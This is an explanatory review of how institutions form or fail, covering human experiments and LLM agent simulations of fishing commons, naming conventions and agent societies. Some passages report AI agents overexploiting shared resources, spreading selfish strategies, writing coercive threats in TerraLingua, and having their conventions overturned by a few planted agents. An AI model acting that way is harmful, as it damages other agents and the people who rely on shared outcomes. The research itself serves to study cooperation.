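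For example, suppose a chief takes 40 of a village's 100 baskets of grain and 20 villagers get 3 each. Equal shares would give everyone almost 5. The villagers would gain about 35 baskets between them, but each would gain less than 2. If a villager would lose more than that by confronting the chief, each will prefer to let somebody else do it, and their children will inherit the same rule.

### Groups that start without institutions

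Laboratory experiments give some idea of how hard it is to do without inherited institutions. Crockett and colleagues put students in a virtual village where each could produce red and blue goods. Half the students needed three reds for every blue, and the others needed two blues for every red. Each was much better at producing the colour they needed more of. A student who worked alone could earn 30 or 26 cents a period, depending on type. If everyone specialised and traded, they could earn 90 and 80 cents, but a student who specialised completely and found no trading partner earned nothing.

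Crockett and colleagues didn't tell the students in their experiment that they could trade. They gave them a chat room, software for dragging goods into one another's houses, and 40 periods to work it out. The researchers ran six sessions of each kind.

| Group | Results by the end |
|---|---|
| Two people | Three groups made nearly all the possible gains from trade and three made almost none |
| Four people | Two groups consisted entirely of stable pairs of specialists, three had one such pair, and one gained little |
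| Eight people | One group made about 60% of the possible gains, and the others made 20% at most |
| Eight people, starting as pairs that merged in stages | Three groups made large gains, two began to gain late, and one made none |

Discovering trade was fairly easy. Of the 18 groups that kept the same size throughout, 16 discovered it, 12 of those by the second period. The hard part was finding a suitable partner and building enough trust to specialise, and this was harder with more people to choose from. Telling four-person groups in advance exactly what they could produce made no important difference.

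The merged groups did better because pairs could establish a way of trading before they met anyone else, and others could then copy it. In one session, a pair that had been producing everything for themselves met two successful traders and switched to full specialisation four periods later. After the last merger, the remaining four people followed, and the group made all the possible gains. However, lasting trade remained an arrangement between partners, and no group in any session invented a general market.

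The software protected each student's goods, so the groups did inherit secure property. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010) describes an experiment without that protection, in which people could freely take each other's goods. In five of six sessions they developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which partners traded by taking from each other, and this displaced theft. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) reports a related experiment in which property emerged in some groups but not others. It emerged when people organised themselves, persuaded one another that all would gain from avoiding theft, and then avoided it. Giving people private means of protecting their goods made results worse on average.

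A group's earlier experience can also affect how well it trades. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2008), people in three villages could get one good only through long-distance trade. Those with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at forming the personal relationships this trade required, which looks like path dependence on a small scale.

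Real communities have also made property rules without a state. Eighteenth-century British whalers hunted slow right whales and gave each whale to the boat attached to it. American whalers hunted sperm whales, which could drag a boat under, so a crew that had harpooned one could let go and still own it as long as it kept chasing. *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) tested whether different prey is enough to produce different rules. In 24 groups of six, students hunted moving circles worth a dollar each. If two students caught the same circle, each got only 25 cents. Different prey was not enough to produce different rules, because the group members also had to be civil-minded.

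All these people brought language and a lifetime of living under rules to the laboratory, so the experiments probably overstate how well people would do with no inheritance at all. Kimbrough compared people with simple computer programs that reciprocated and learned by trial and error. The programs behaved much like people when the software protected property. When it didn't, people invented mutual taking, which the programs failed to predict. Once Kimbrough gave the programs this convention as an option, they adopted it and matched the human results again.

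## When do borrowed or imposed institutions fail?

Kimbrough could give the programs the right convention because people had already invented it in the same virtual village. Designers rarely have that advantage. They usually choose rules for a society that doesn't exist yet, or copy them from one that differs in ways they haven't noticed.

### What a designer cannot know

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the best-known argument against central design. It argues that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. Nobody can pass all of this to a planning board, partly because statistics lump together things whose differences matter for the decision. Prices solve part of the problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands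 of users economise on it, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

Hayek's essay is about planners who decide how an economy uses its resources. He later explored spontaneous order, or order that nobody designed, in *Law, Legislation, and Liberty*. The essay's argument also applies to rules if an old rule reflects many people's adjustments to local circumstances, as a spring fishing ban might even when no villager knows its purpose. An outsider who writes a new rule starts without those adjustments.

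An imposed catch limit can fail if fish grow more slowly than its designer expected. In GovSim's lake, a monthly limit of 10 tons per fisher is exactly right if the remaining fish double each month. Suppose they grow by only half. Five fishers who keep to the limit take 50 tons from a stock of 100, and the remaining 50 grow to 75. They take another 50, and the remaining 25 grow to 37.5. In the third month, the fishers can empty the lake without breaking the limit. The sustainable catch was just under 6.7 tons each per month. The fishers could have seen the shortfall after one month, but the limit's designer may not be there to see it.

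This is an argument against fixing the catch limit in advance, but a much weaker one against supplying a procedure for choosing it. Hayek accepted that suitably chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, and that people on the spot need information about what is happening elsewhere. A designer could therefore give the fishers a monthly count of the fish and a voting rule, and let them set the limit.

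### Rules that last

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared resources. In 1990 she proposed eight design principles that characterise their institutions.

| Principle | What it would mean on the lake |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which waters the rules cover and who may fish there |
| Fit with local conditions, and benefits in proportion to costs | Catch limits follow the state of the stock, and those who do more of the upkeep may take more |
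| Collective choice | Most of the fishers can take part in changing the rules |
| Monitoring | People who fish there, or who answer to the fishers, check the catches and the stock |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small fine, and repeated offences bring larger ones |
| Conflict resolution | The fishers have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes |
| A recognised right to organise | Outside authorities let the fishers make their own rules |
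| Nested organisation | If the lake belongs to a larger system, local groups handle local matters and wider bodies handle the rest |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported, though they also proposed a reformulation. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, writes that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than users do.

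The principles describe regimes that survived, so they don't show that users always do better. A community whose members already trust one another may also find it easier both to follow the principles and to look after its fishery. The principles are compatible with seeding, since a designer can give a group monitors, graduated fines and the power to amend its rules, and researchers have coded the principles into software agents. The second principle is the hardest to supply from outside because it requires knowledge of local conditions.

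### Importing a legal system

Countries have often imported each other's laws, and these imports provide the largest body of evidence on institutional transplants, which are institutions developed in one society and used in another. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, compared 49 countries. Ten of them, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, had developed their formal legal order largely by themselves. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century.

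Berkowitz and colleagues then classed an importing country as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its population already knew the law's basic principles. Only 11 countries qualified, and the other 28 were unreceptive. Japan qualified because it adapted the law. Its reformers brought in Western rules gradually through court decisions, drafted codes on the French model, then relied mainly on the German one and left room for local custom. Australia qualified because British settlers already knew English law and brought it with them, although this coding doesn't account for whether the Aboriginal population knew it.

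The outcome was legality, an index of how well legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995. It combines ratings of the judiciary, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the government would seize property or break contracts. Unreceptive importers scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower, after controlling for a country's legal tradition and its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Receptive importers did as well as the countries that had developed their own law, so borrowing by itself did no measurable harm.

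The quality of the written law does not explain why the unreceptive importers' courts and officials were less effective. On a separate index, their statutes protected shareholders about as well as those of the originating countries (2.9 against 3.0) and creditors slightly better (2.6 against 2.0), though neither difference was statistically significant.

Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that a receptive transplant would have raised Colombia's income per head in 1994 from $1,400 to about $3,785. This assumes that the regression captures the causal effect of transplant type. OECD membership had a larger estimated effect on legality than transplant type did, and the two overlap heavily. Only four of the 28 unreceptive importers were OECD members, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of how a country imported its law from the effects of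 other differences between rich and poor countries.

The coding also required judgement. A Hong Kong ordinance of 1844 applied English law except where local circumstances made it inappropriate, but Berkowitz and colleagues did not count this as adaptation. They coded Hong Kong as unreceptive, along with Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and all four became rich. The legal scholar Bakardjieva Engelbrekt warns of the risk of working with ideal types in this field, and the "receptive" country is an ideal type. Still, the estimated effect held up when Berkowitz and colleagues recoded several disputed countries, and it was somewhat larger with a different measure of legality for 1997–98.

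### Form without function

In *Institutional Stickiness and the New Development Economics* (2008), Peter Boettke, Christopher Coyne and Peter Leeson call an institution sticky if it takes hold where somebody introduces it. They expect institutions that grow out of local practice to be the stickiest, followed by those a country's own government introduces, and then those foreigners introduce. They explain failed transplants by arguing that people need practical know-how and shared beliefs to make an institution work, and get these from the institutions they already have. A new village court, for example, should do better if it builds on the way villagers already settle disputes.

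The theory becomes circular if the only evidence of a good fit is that the institution lasted. Testing it requires judging the fit before knowing whether the institution lasts.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a different problem in *Building State Capability* (2017), which is that governments often copy the visible features of a successful institution without its function. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that look like venomous ones. A country might set up an anti-corruption agency with a statute, offices and staff, but never prosecute anyone powerful. The agency can still satisfy foreign donors, who find it easier to check that an agency exists than that it works. Schauer's *The Politics and Incentives of Legal Transplantation* (2000) similarly proposes that political, economic and reputational incentives affect which laws countries copy,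 whether or not the laws work. Andrews and colleagues recommend starting from a problem local people want to solve and making small changes that they can assess and revise.

Berkowitz and colleagues give several examples of countries that adopted the form of a legal institution without its function. In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations while that requirement was still common in Europe, then introduced it at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it. Russia's imported corporate law was the most sophisticated in the former Soviet Union, but companies there systematically violated shareholders' rights.

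### Joining an institution that someone else designed

Experiments can separate some of the influences that occur together in historical cases. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between two ready-made institutions. Groups of 12 played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each participant joined either a community with sanctions or one without, then played a public goods game with the others in that community. Each had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning community could spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

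| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Share of participants, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Most people avoided the sanctions at first, and those who accepted them earned less. By the end, almost everyone had joined the sanctioning community, and its members earned close to 52 tokens, the amount each would earn if everyone contributed fully and nobody spent anything on sanctions. An experimenter who stopped after four rounds would have concluded that sanctions made people worse off.

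The original experiment had only 84 participants. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the earnings advantage of sanctions was too small to be statistically reliable. The initial aversion to sanctions did not replicate, since more than half of the participants in every laboratory chose them from the first round. But sanctions still cost more than they gained early on, and in Valencia the gains exceeded the costs only after round 10.

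This is good evidence that people will accept an institution they had no part in designing, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants could leave at any time, and they saw the average earnings in both communities before each choice. The institution also prescribed very little, since it gave members the means to punish and let them decide what deserved punishment. Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors.

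### The same rule, voted in or imposed

People who move to a sanctioning community may be more cooperative than those who stay away, and people who vote for a rule may be more willing to follow it. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated this selection effect from the effect of voting.

They put 276 students into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40 each. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the defector 60. After ten rounds, the students voted on a fine that would reduce the lone defector's 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, but only just. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperation pays when

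50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p),

so p has to exceed 30/32, or about 94%. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and whether the fine works depends heavily on what people expect of each other.

A computer then randomly chose whether to count each group's votes. If it ignored them, it also randomly chose whether to impose the fine. The students learned which of these had happened. Some groups therefore got the fine because they had voted for it, and others got it by chance. In the groups that voted for the fine, 76% of students had supported it, compared with 52% in the groups that got it by chance. Comparing these groups directly would mislead, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had cast the same vote.

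In an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, 82% of those who had voted for the fine cooperated in the next round if their group had voted it in, compared with 58% if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that had adopted the fine by vote than in groups that had rejected it by vote. The researchers attribute 8% of that difference to selection, 66% to the fine itself and 26% to the group having chosen it.

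A vote also reveals that others support the rule, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions in which the computer imposed the fine but told some students that at least two members of their group had voted for it. Supporters who received this message cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below the 82% among supporters when the vote decided. Information about votes seems to explain only about a fifth of the effect of voting.

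These results are weaker evidence against imposing rules than they might seem. Most of the fine's effect on cooperation did not depend on the students choosing it. Over the ten rounds after the vote, average cooperation was 33% in groups where the computer imposed the fine and about 11% where it imposed the original game. The students also did not reliably choose well, since 47% voted against a fine that could have made cooperation stable. In a later review, Dal Bó reports a new experiment in which voting for efficient institutions may depend on how well people understand their environment.

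The benefit of voting may also be limited to situations where people depend on each other. *The Democracy Effect* confirms the benefit in the 2010 data with a different statistical method, but finds none in an experiment where each person's pay was independent of everyone else's effort. That would make sense if choosing a rule together helps people coordinate.

### Conditions that experiments on agents can test

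This evidence suggests five conditions under which agents are likely to benefit from an institution they did not create. No single study tests all five.

| Condition | A test with artificial agents |
|---|---|
| Members understand the rules | Before play begins, ask each agent how the rules apply to cases that the text does not mention |
| The institution performs its function | Count the violations and the share that led to a penalty, and compare the results with those of a group that has only the text |
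| The rules fit the environment, and members can change them | Halve the growth rate of the fish midway and see whether the group lowers its limit in time |
| Members have a say | Let the agents vote, ignore some votes at random, and compare agents that voted the same way |
| The institution has time to repay its early costs | Report earnings for every round, and continue well past the point where they level off |

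The answers may differ between models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the two-community game played by language models, in which the share of choices in favour of sanctions ranged from 28% to 100% depending on the model.

The measured effect of an institution depends on the control group as well as the model. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave groups of five agents a manager who could punish and reward. The share of decisions in which agents contributed anything rose from 16% to 100% for Grok 3, and from 0% to between 56% and 76% for Qwen Plus. However, only the groups with a manager could talk in that comparison. In a separate test, communication without a manager brought Grok 3 to 95% and Qwen Plus to 62%, so the manager may have added very little.

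## What happens when AI agents start without governance?

To measure what a manager, a court or a constitution adds, an experimenter has to know how the same agents do without one. Researchers have run many experiments without these institutions on language models since 2024. The agents get a game or a small world, and often a way to talk, but usually no rules about how to treat each other and no one to enforce them. If the agents only have to match each other's choices, they reach a shared convention quickly and reliably. If each gains by defecting, the outcome depends on the model, the size of the group, how generous the agents are at the start, and sometimes chance.

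### Agreeing on a name

The easiest test is a naming game where no agent has a reason to prefer one outcome over another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with groups of 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and is not told that it belongs to a group.

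All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 20 to 40 runs each. With every model, the agents in a group came to use the same letter, and this took no more than 15 rounds except with Llama 2, the oldest model. Groups of 200 agents settled on a letter at about the same speed.

Shoham and Tennenholtz had to give their simpler programs a learning rule, but the language models supplied their own. In a version with only two names, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches.

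The group tends to settle on M, although testing single agents at the start would have revealed no bias. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third encounter, the share had risen to 56.3%, because agents reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. These differences compound as agents meet partners who already favour M.

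Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can change a group's convention. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had adopted. The 2% came from Llama 3 groups of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any of these added agents. A convention that agents reach easily may therefore be easy for an attacker to change.

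### Early experiments with conflicting interests

In the fishing game, an agent that takes more than its share of the lake's fish gains immediately. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and on two mathematically equivalent ones, about sheep grazing a pasture and factories polluting a river. Each model played each game five times. GPT-4o did best and sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did, and they usually exhausted the resource within a month or two.

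Much of this seems to have been a failure of foresight. In one variant, each agent's instructions stated how much the group could take before the stock would start to shrink. (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse" (2025)* reprints the sentence.) Groups with this information lasted significantly longer, although it was not a rule and nobody enforced it. Part of a catch limit's benefit may therefore come from the information it gives agents about how much they can safely take. Communication also reduced overuse by 21%, and 62% of what the agents said to each other was negotiation.

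Even the groups that did well were fragile. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a fifth that had not seen the history and cared only about its own profit. The share of groups that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch fewer fish.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied generosity between agents that never meet the same partner twice. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units. In every round, one member of each pair may give units to the other, who receives double, and agents alternate between giving and receiving. After 12 rounds, agents have 10 units each if nobody gives, and an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything. A donor gets nothing back from the agent it helped, so it benefits only if later partners, who see a short record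 of recent donations, reward it.

After each game the richer half survives, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This repeats for ten generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became far richer on average than the others. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved little, and GPT-4o groups became less generous in all five of their runs. In one comparison of strategies, a first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving away 20% of its units, and a tenth-generation agent planned 6%. Claude's planned opening gift rose from 40% to 62%.

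Cooperation rose substantially in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection, but five runs are too few to establish this.

In another version, agents could give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters, which made them much poorer, while GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Claude groups became richer but punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful of times across all five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have made them richer, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be luck.

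### Newer models on the lake

All the models in those two experiments are now old. In Rehm's 2026 fishery, eight newer models played a similar game, except that an agent starves if it catches less than 7 tons in a month and has no savings to cover the gap. Five agents therefore need 35 tons a month, and a full lake can replace 50 tons. The table covers only the groups that could not pass laws.

| Model | Groups (of 5) in which everyone survived the year | Average months completed | Average number alive after 12 months |
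|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

Everyone survived in 21 of the 40 groups, almost the same proportion as GPT-4o's 8 out of 15 in 2024. The two results are not really comparable, because nobody could starve in the older game and the models found sheep and factories harder than fish. The kind of failure did change. In 2024, between 11% and 47% of individual catches, depending on the model, were larger than the whole group could safely take. In Rehm's runs, this share never exceeded about 1%. When newer agents ruined a lake, it was mostly because moderate catches added up to too much.

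The models also failed in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups overfished every month and soon had no fish left. Mistral Large 3 groups never overfished, so their lake was full every month, yet on average more than three of the five agents starved. GPT-5.4 Mini agents each took exactly the 7 tons they needed, which was safe but left 30% of the sustainable catch uncaught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups fished much closer to the limit and caught more in total, even though two of the five groups failed.

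Rehm also ran versions in which the lake shrinks. With a final capacity of 65 tons, the early surplus only just makes up for the later shortage, and everyone survived in 2 of 40 groups. GPT-5.4 Mini groups kept catching about 35 tons a month in total, and all five lakes ran out of fish after eight months. With a final capacity of 56 tons, no group had everyone survive, but this is weak evidence about cooperation because fishing alone could not feed five agents. Five of the eight models are their makers' small versions, so larger ones may do better.

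### Copying whoever does best

A group that starts badly might still improve if its members copy what works. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of people who use AI assistants. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies for three games and turned them into short programs. Half of the strategies were meant to serve the user and the other half to serve the group.

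The three games are a public goods game, a common-pool resource game, and a collective-risk game in which everybody benefits if at least half of the players contribute. Each of 512 simulated users runs one program, which plays in random groups of 4 or 64. The user then tends to switch to the model and attitude of a user who earned more. The programs cannot communicate, and they receive only the number of players who cooperated in the previous round. The percentages in the table are averages over 100 runs of each setting, where 0% is the worst total the players could have earned and 100% is the best.

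| Game | Earnings, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded assistants, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded assistants, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Group size matters partly because it changes how much a contributor gets back. Contributions double in this public goods game, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four, but about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all assistants are group-minded, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of group-minded assistants, but practically no group of 64 will. The members of such a group of four do well enough for others to copy them.

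In Boyd and Richerson's model of human groups, copying successful neighbours spreads good norms because the groups last and people can see which ones prosper. Here the groups constantly re-form and users compare only their own earnings, so copying mostly spreads selfishness. Real users may switch less readily, and real agents can often talk to each other. Still, Willis and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, in which AI companies' web crawlers competed for training data and knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

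### When agents don't know the payoffs

In most of these games, the instructions explained how actions lead to rewards. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) left out that explanation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents harvest a shared stock, consume a fixed amount each round and die if they run out. They have to learn from experience how much their effort yields and how overuse affects the stock. They can also see how some of the other agents are doing and give up some of their own resources to punish another agent.

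Each round, the agents propose and vote on a sentence stating the group's norm. These groups therefore start with a simple institution, but the agents must decide what it requires and do any punishing themselves.

The experiment paired each of two environments with each of two starting attitudes. At half of its 100-unit capacity, the fish stock grew by 5 units a round in the harsh environment and 15 in the rich one. Agents began with either an altruistic belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful. The researchers tested seven models and ran each condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds. They stopped a run when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved.

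| | Altruistic start | Selfish start |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh environment | Larger models last longer than with a selfish start, and smaller ones collapse early | Larger models collapse sooner, and smaller ones still collapse early |
| Rich environment | Agents on smaller models sometimes take too little and starve | Smaller models often last longer, and DeepSeek-R1 often reaches round 50 |

In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival and the starting attitude for only 2%. DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted longer than those of every other model, and the differences were statistically reliable. They adjusted their target early and cautiously raised it after round 40, whereas GPT-4o groups barely changed theirs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups typically lasted about 30 rounds, whatever their starting attitude. In the harsh environment, differences between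 models were much smaller, and only one pair differed by a statistically reliable amount.

Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither the vote nor information about how others were doing, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only the vote. Selfish groups with only the vote lasted 38 rounds, sometimes longer than selfish groups that had both. This may be because selfish agents who can see who is doing well imitate someone who has just overfished. The vote didn't help every model, though, and GPT-4o groups with only the vote lasted less than 17 rounds.

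### Worlds without a set task

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world where agents have no task except to live. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasts up to 3,000 steps. The agents need food, live for at most 100 steps and can use energy to produce offspring. They can give energy to others or take it from them, and they can write texts that remain on the grid after they die. They start without a founding document, unlike the agents in Emergence World, another simulated society, which began with a constitution. All the agents run on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The study covers eight conditions, with five runs of each.

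The agents shared energy, divided up work and wrote maps, guides and, rarely, rules. Late in one run, a text appeared with an order for everyone to report to a particular square and a threat against those who refused. Others replied with manifestos for independence, and a new text contained a threat to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. The dispute lasted 187 steps, longer than any agent can live, so later generations must have picked it up from the texts. But a written command is not yet a norm, because the other agents may ignore it. The counts of norms and conflicts come from another language model's labelling of the logs.

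Shared texts helped the agents organise but were not necessary for survival. When agents could write texts but not read existing ones, they divided up less work and built less collective memory. Yet their populations lasted longest, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in the main condition.

Populations with plenty of food lasted only 419 steps, and their groups fought more over territory and dominance. These agents also had a longer memory, of 20 steps instead of one. With scarce food, the longer memory alone reduced survival to 755 steps, so it probably explains part of the difference.

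Moltbook is a public forum, far larger than any of these worlds, whose members are all AI agents. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined the site when it had about 2.6 million agents. Their study is the source of reports that the agents interact without converging on shared norms. They converted each post into a point in a space where posts with similar meanings lie close together. After the first burst of activity, the average position hardly moved from day to day, but individual posts stayed far apart. A newspaper can similarly keep the same mix of subjects although its articles have little in common.

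Moltbook's agents mostly did not adapt what they wrote to votes, comments or the agents they talked to. None stayed influential for long, and the agents did not agree on which of them were influential. This is good evidence that contact alone does not make agents alike, but weaker evidence that they have no norms, because the researchers mainly measured what agents write about and whom they pay attention to. People on a forum can disagree about every topic they discuss and still share firm expectations about spam or insults. Moltbook's agents also had little to gain by agreeing, whereas agents in the naming game lost points every time they failed to match.

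### Why conflict makes the difference

Language models, like Shoham and Tennenholtz's programs, readily form conventions when their interests align but cooperate unreliably when their interests conflict. Agents can settle on a letter by repeating whatever just worked, but doing the same on the lake leads to overfishing. To cooperate there, they have to look beyond the immediate result, and models vary widely in how well they do that.

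Agents can also cooperate out of habit, without responding to the situation. In the collective-risk game, contributions are wasted once half of the group has contributed, yet groups made up mostly of group-minded strategies from Willis and colleagues' models contributed too much. The GPT-5.4 Mini agents that kept taking their usual catch from a shrinking lake may be another case. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) sets out a test that varies the size of the shared risk and the behaviour of an agent's partners. Only an agent that responds to incentives, rather than cooperating by default, should change its choices when these change.

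A group's total cooperation can also be misleading. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language models with people in repeated dilemmas on networks, and finds that models can match people as a group without behaving like them individually. An experimenter who sees a group cooperate should therefore change the environment, or add a greedy newcomer, before concluding that the group has a norm.

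## Do language-model agents ever start from nothing?

When researchers say that agents without governance start from scratch, as they often do, they mean only that nobody has given the agents rules for their society. The fishers on the lake run on models that learned from human writing about quotas, overgrazed commons, courts and fair shares, and that developers then trained to behave in certain ways. The results of a run without governance therefore come partly from the agents' interaction and partly from their earlier training.

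### What a model inherits

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model on examples of good answers, and then usually with ratings or rewards, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want.

Pretraining resembles inheriting a culture, because it passes on what earlier generations worked out and wrote down. But a child learns many rules by breaking them and getting scolded, while a model in pretraining only reads about this happening. This may be one reason the models in NormGym were so bad at picking up unwritten norms. Copies of one model also inherit exactly the same culture. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers needed a court because they disagreed about what counts as cheating. In contrast, five fishers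 that run on the same model probably start with similar ideas of a fair catch, though five that run on different models may not.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides direct evidence that this inheritance affects conduct. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems. Text about AI lowered the models' scores on an alignment test when their instructions cast them as AI assistants, and extra text that portrayed AI favorably raised their scores. The effects persisted through post-training.

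A tendency to cooperate can also come from pretraining. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) measures which action Llama 3 8B favours at each layer when it plays a prisoner's dilemma. In the base model, the tendency to cooperate passes 60% by layer 13, peaks near 99% at layers 27 and 28, and stays dominant through the final layer. The instruction-tuned version shifts back towards defection in the final layer. In this model, at least, post-training restrained a tendency that was already present after pretraining.

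Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Coopshift*. They took seven families of open models at three stages of training and had copies of each model play one another for 200 rounds. The table gives the range of average cooperation across four payoff settings when the models could see the last 40 rounds.

| Game | Base model | After training on examples | After training on preferences or rewards |
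|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Common-pool resource | 62–68% | 27–33% | 20–26% |
| Donation (pay a cost to benefit two others) | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |

The base models may be less cooperative than they look. In the donation game, they gave just over half the time, about as often as if they were choosing at random, whether the others gained 2.4 times what the donor gave up or only 1.1 times. Random choice can't explain all their behavior, though, since they joined about 87% of the time in a game where a project succeeds only if enough players join.

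The amount of history in the prompt mattered too. Across six games, showing the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the final stage of training. So if an experimenter introduces a court and also gives the agents a longer record of past behaviour, the drop in cooperation from the longer record could hide a benefit from the court.

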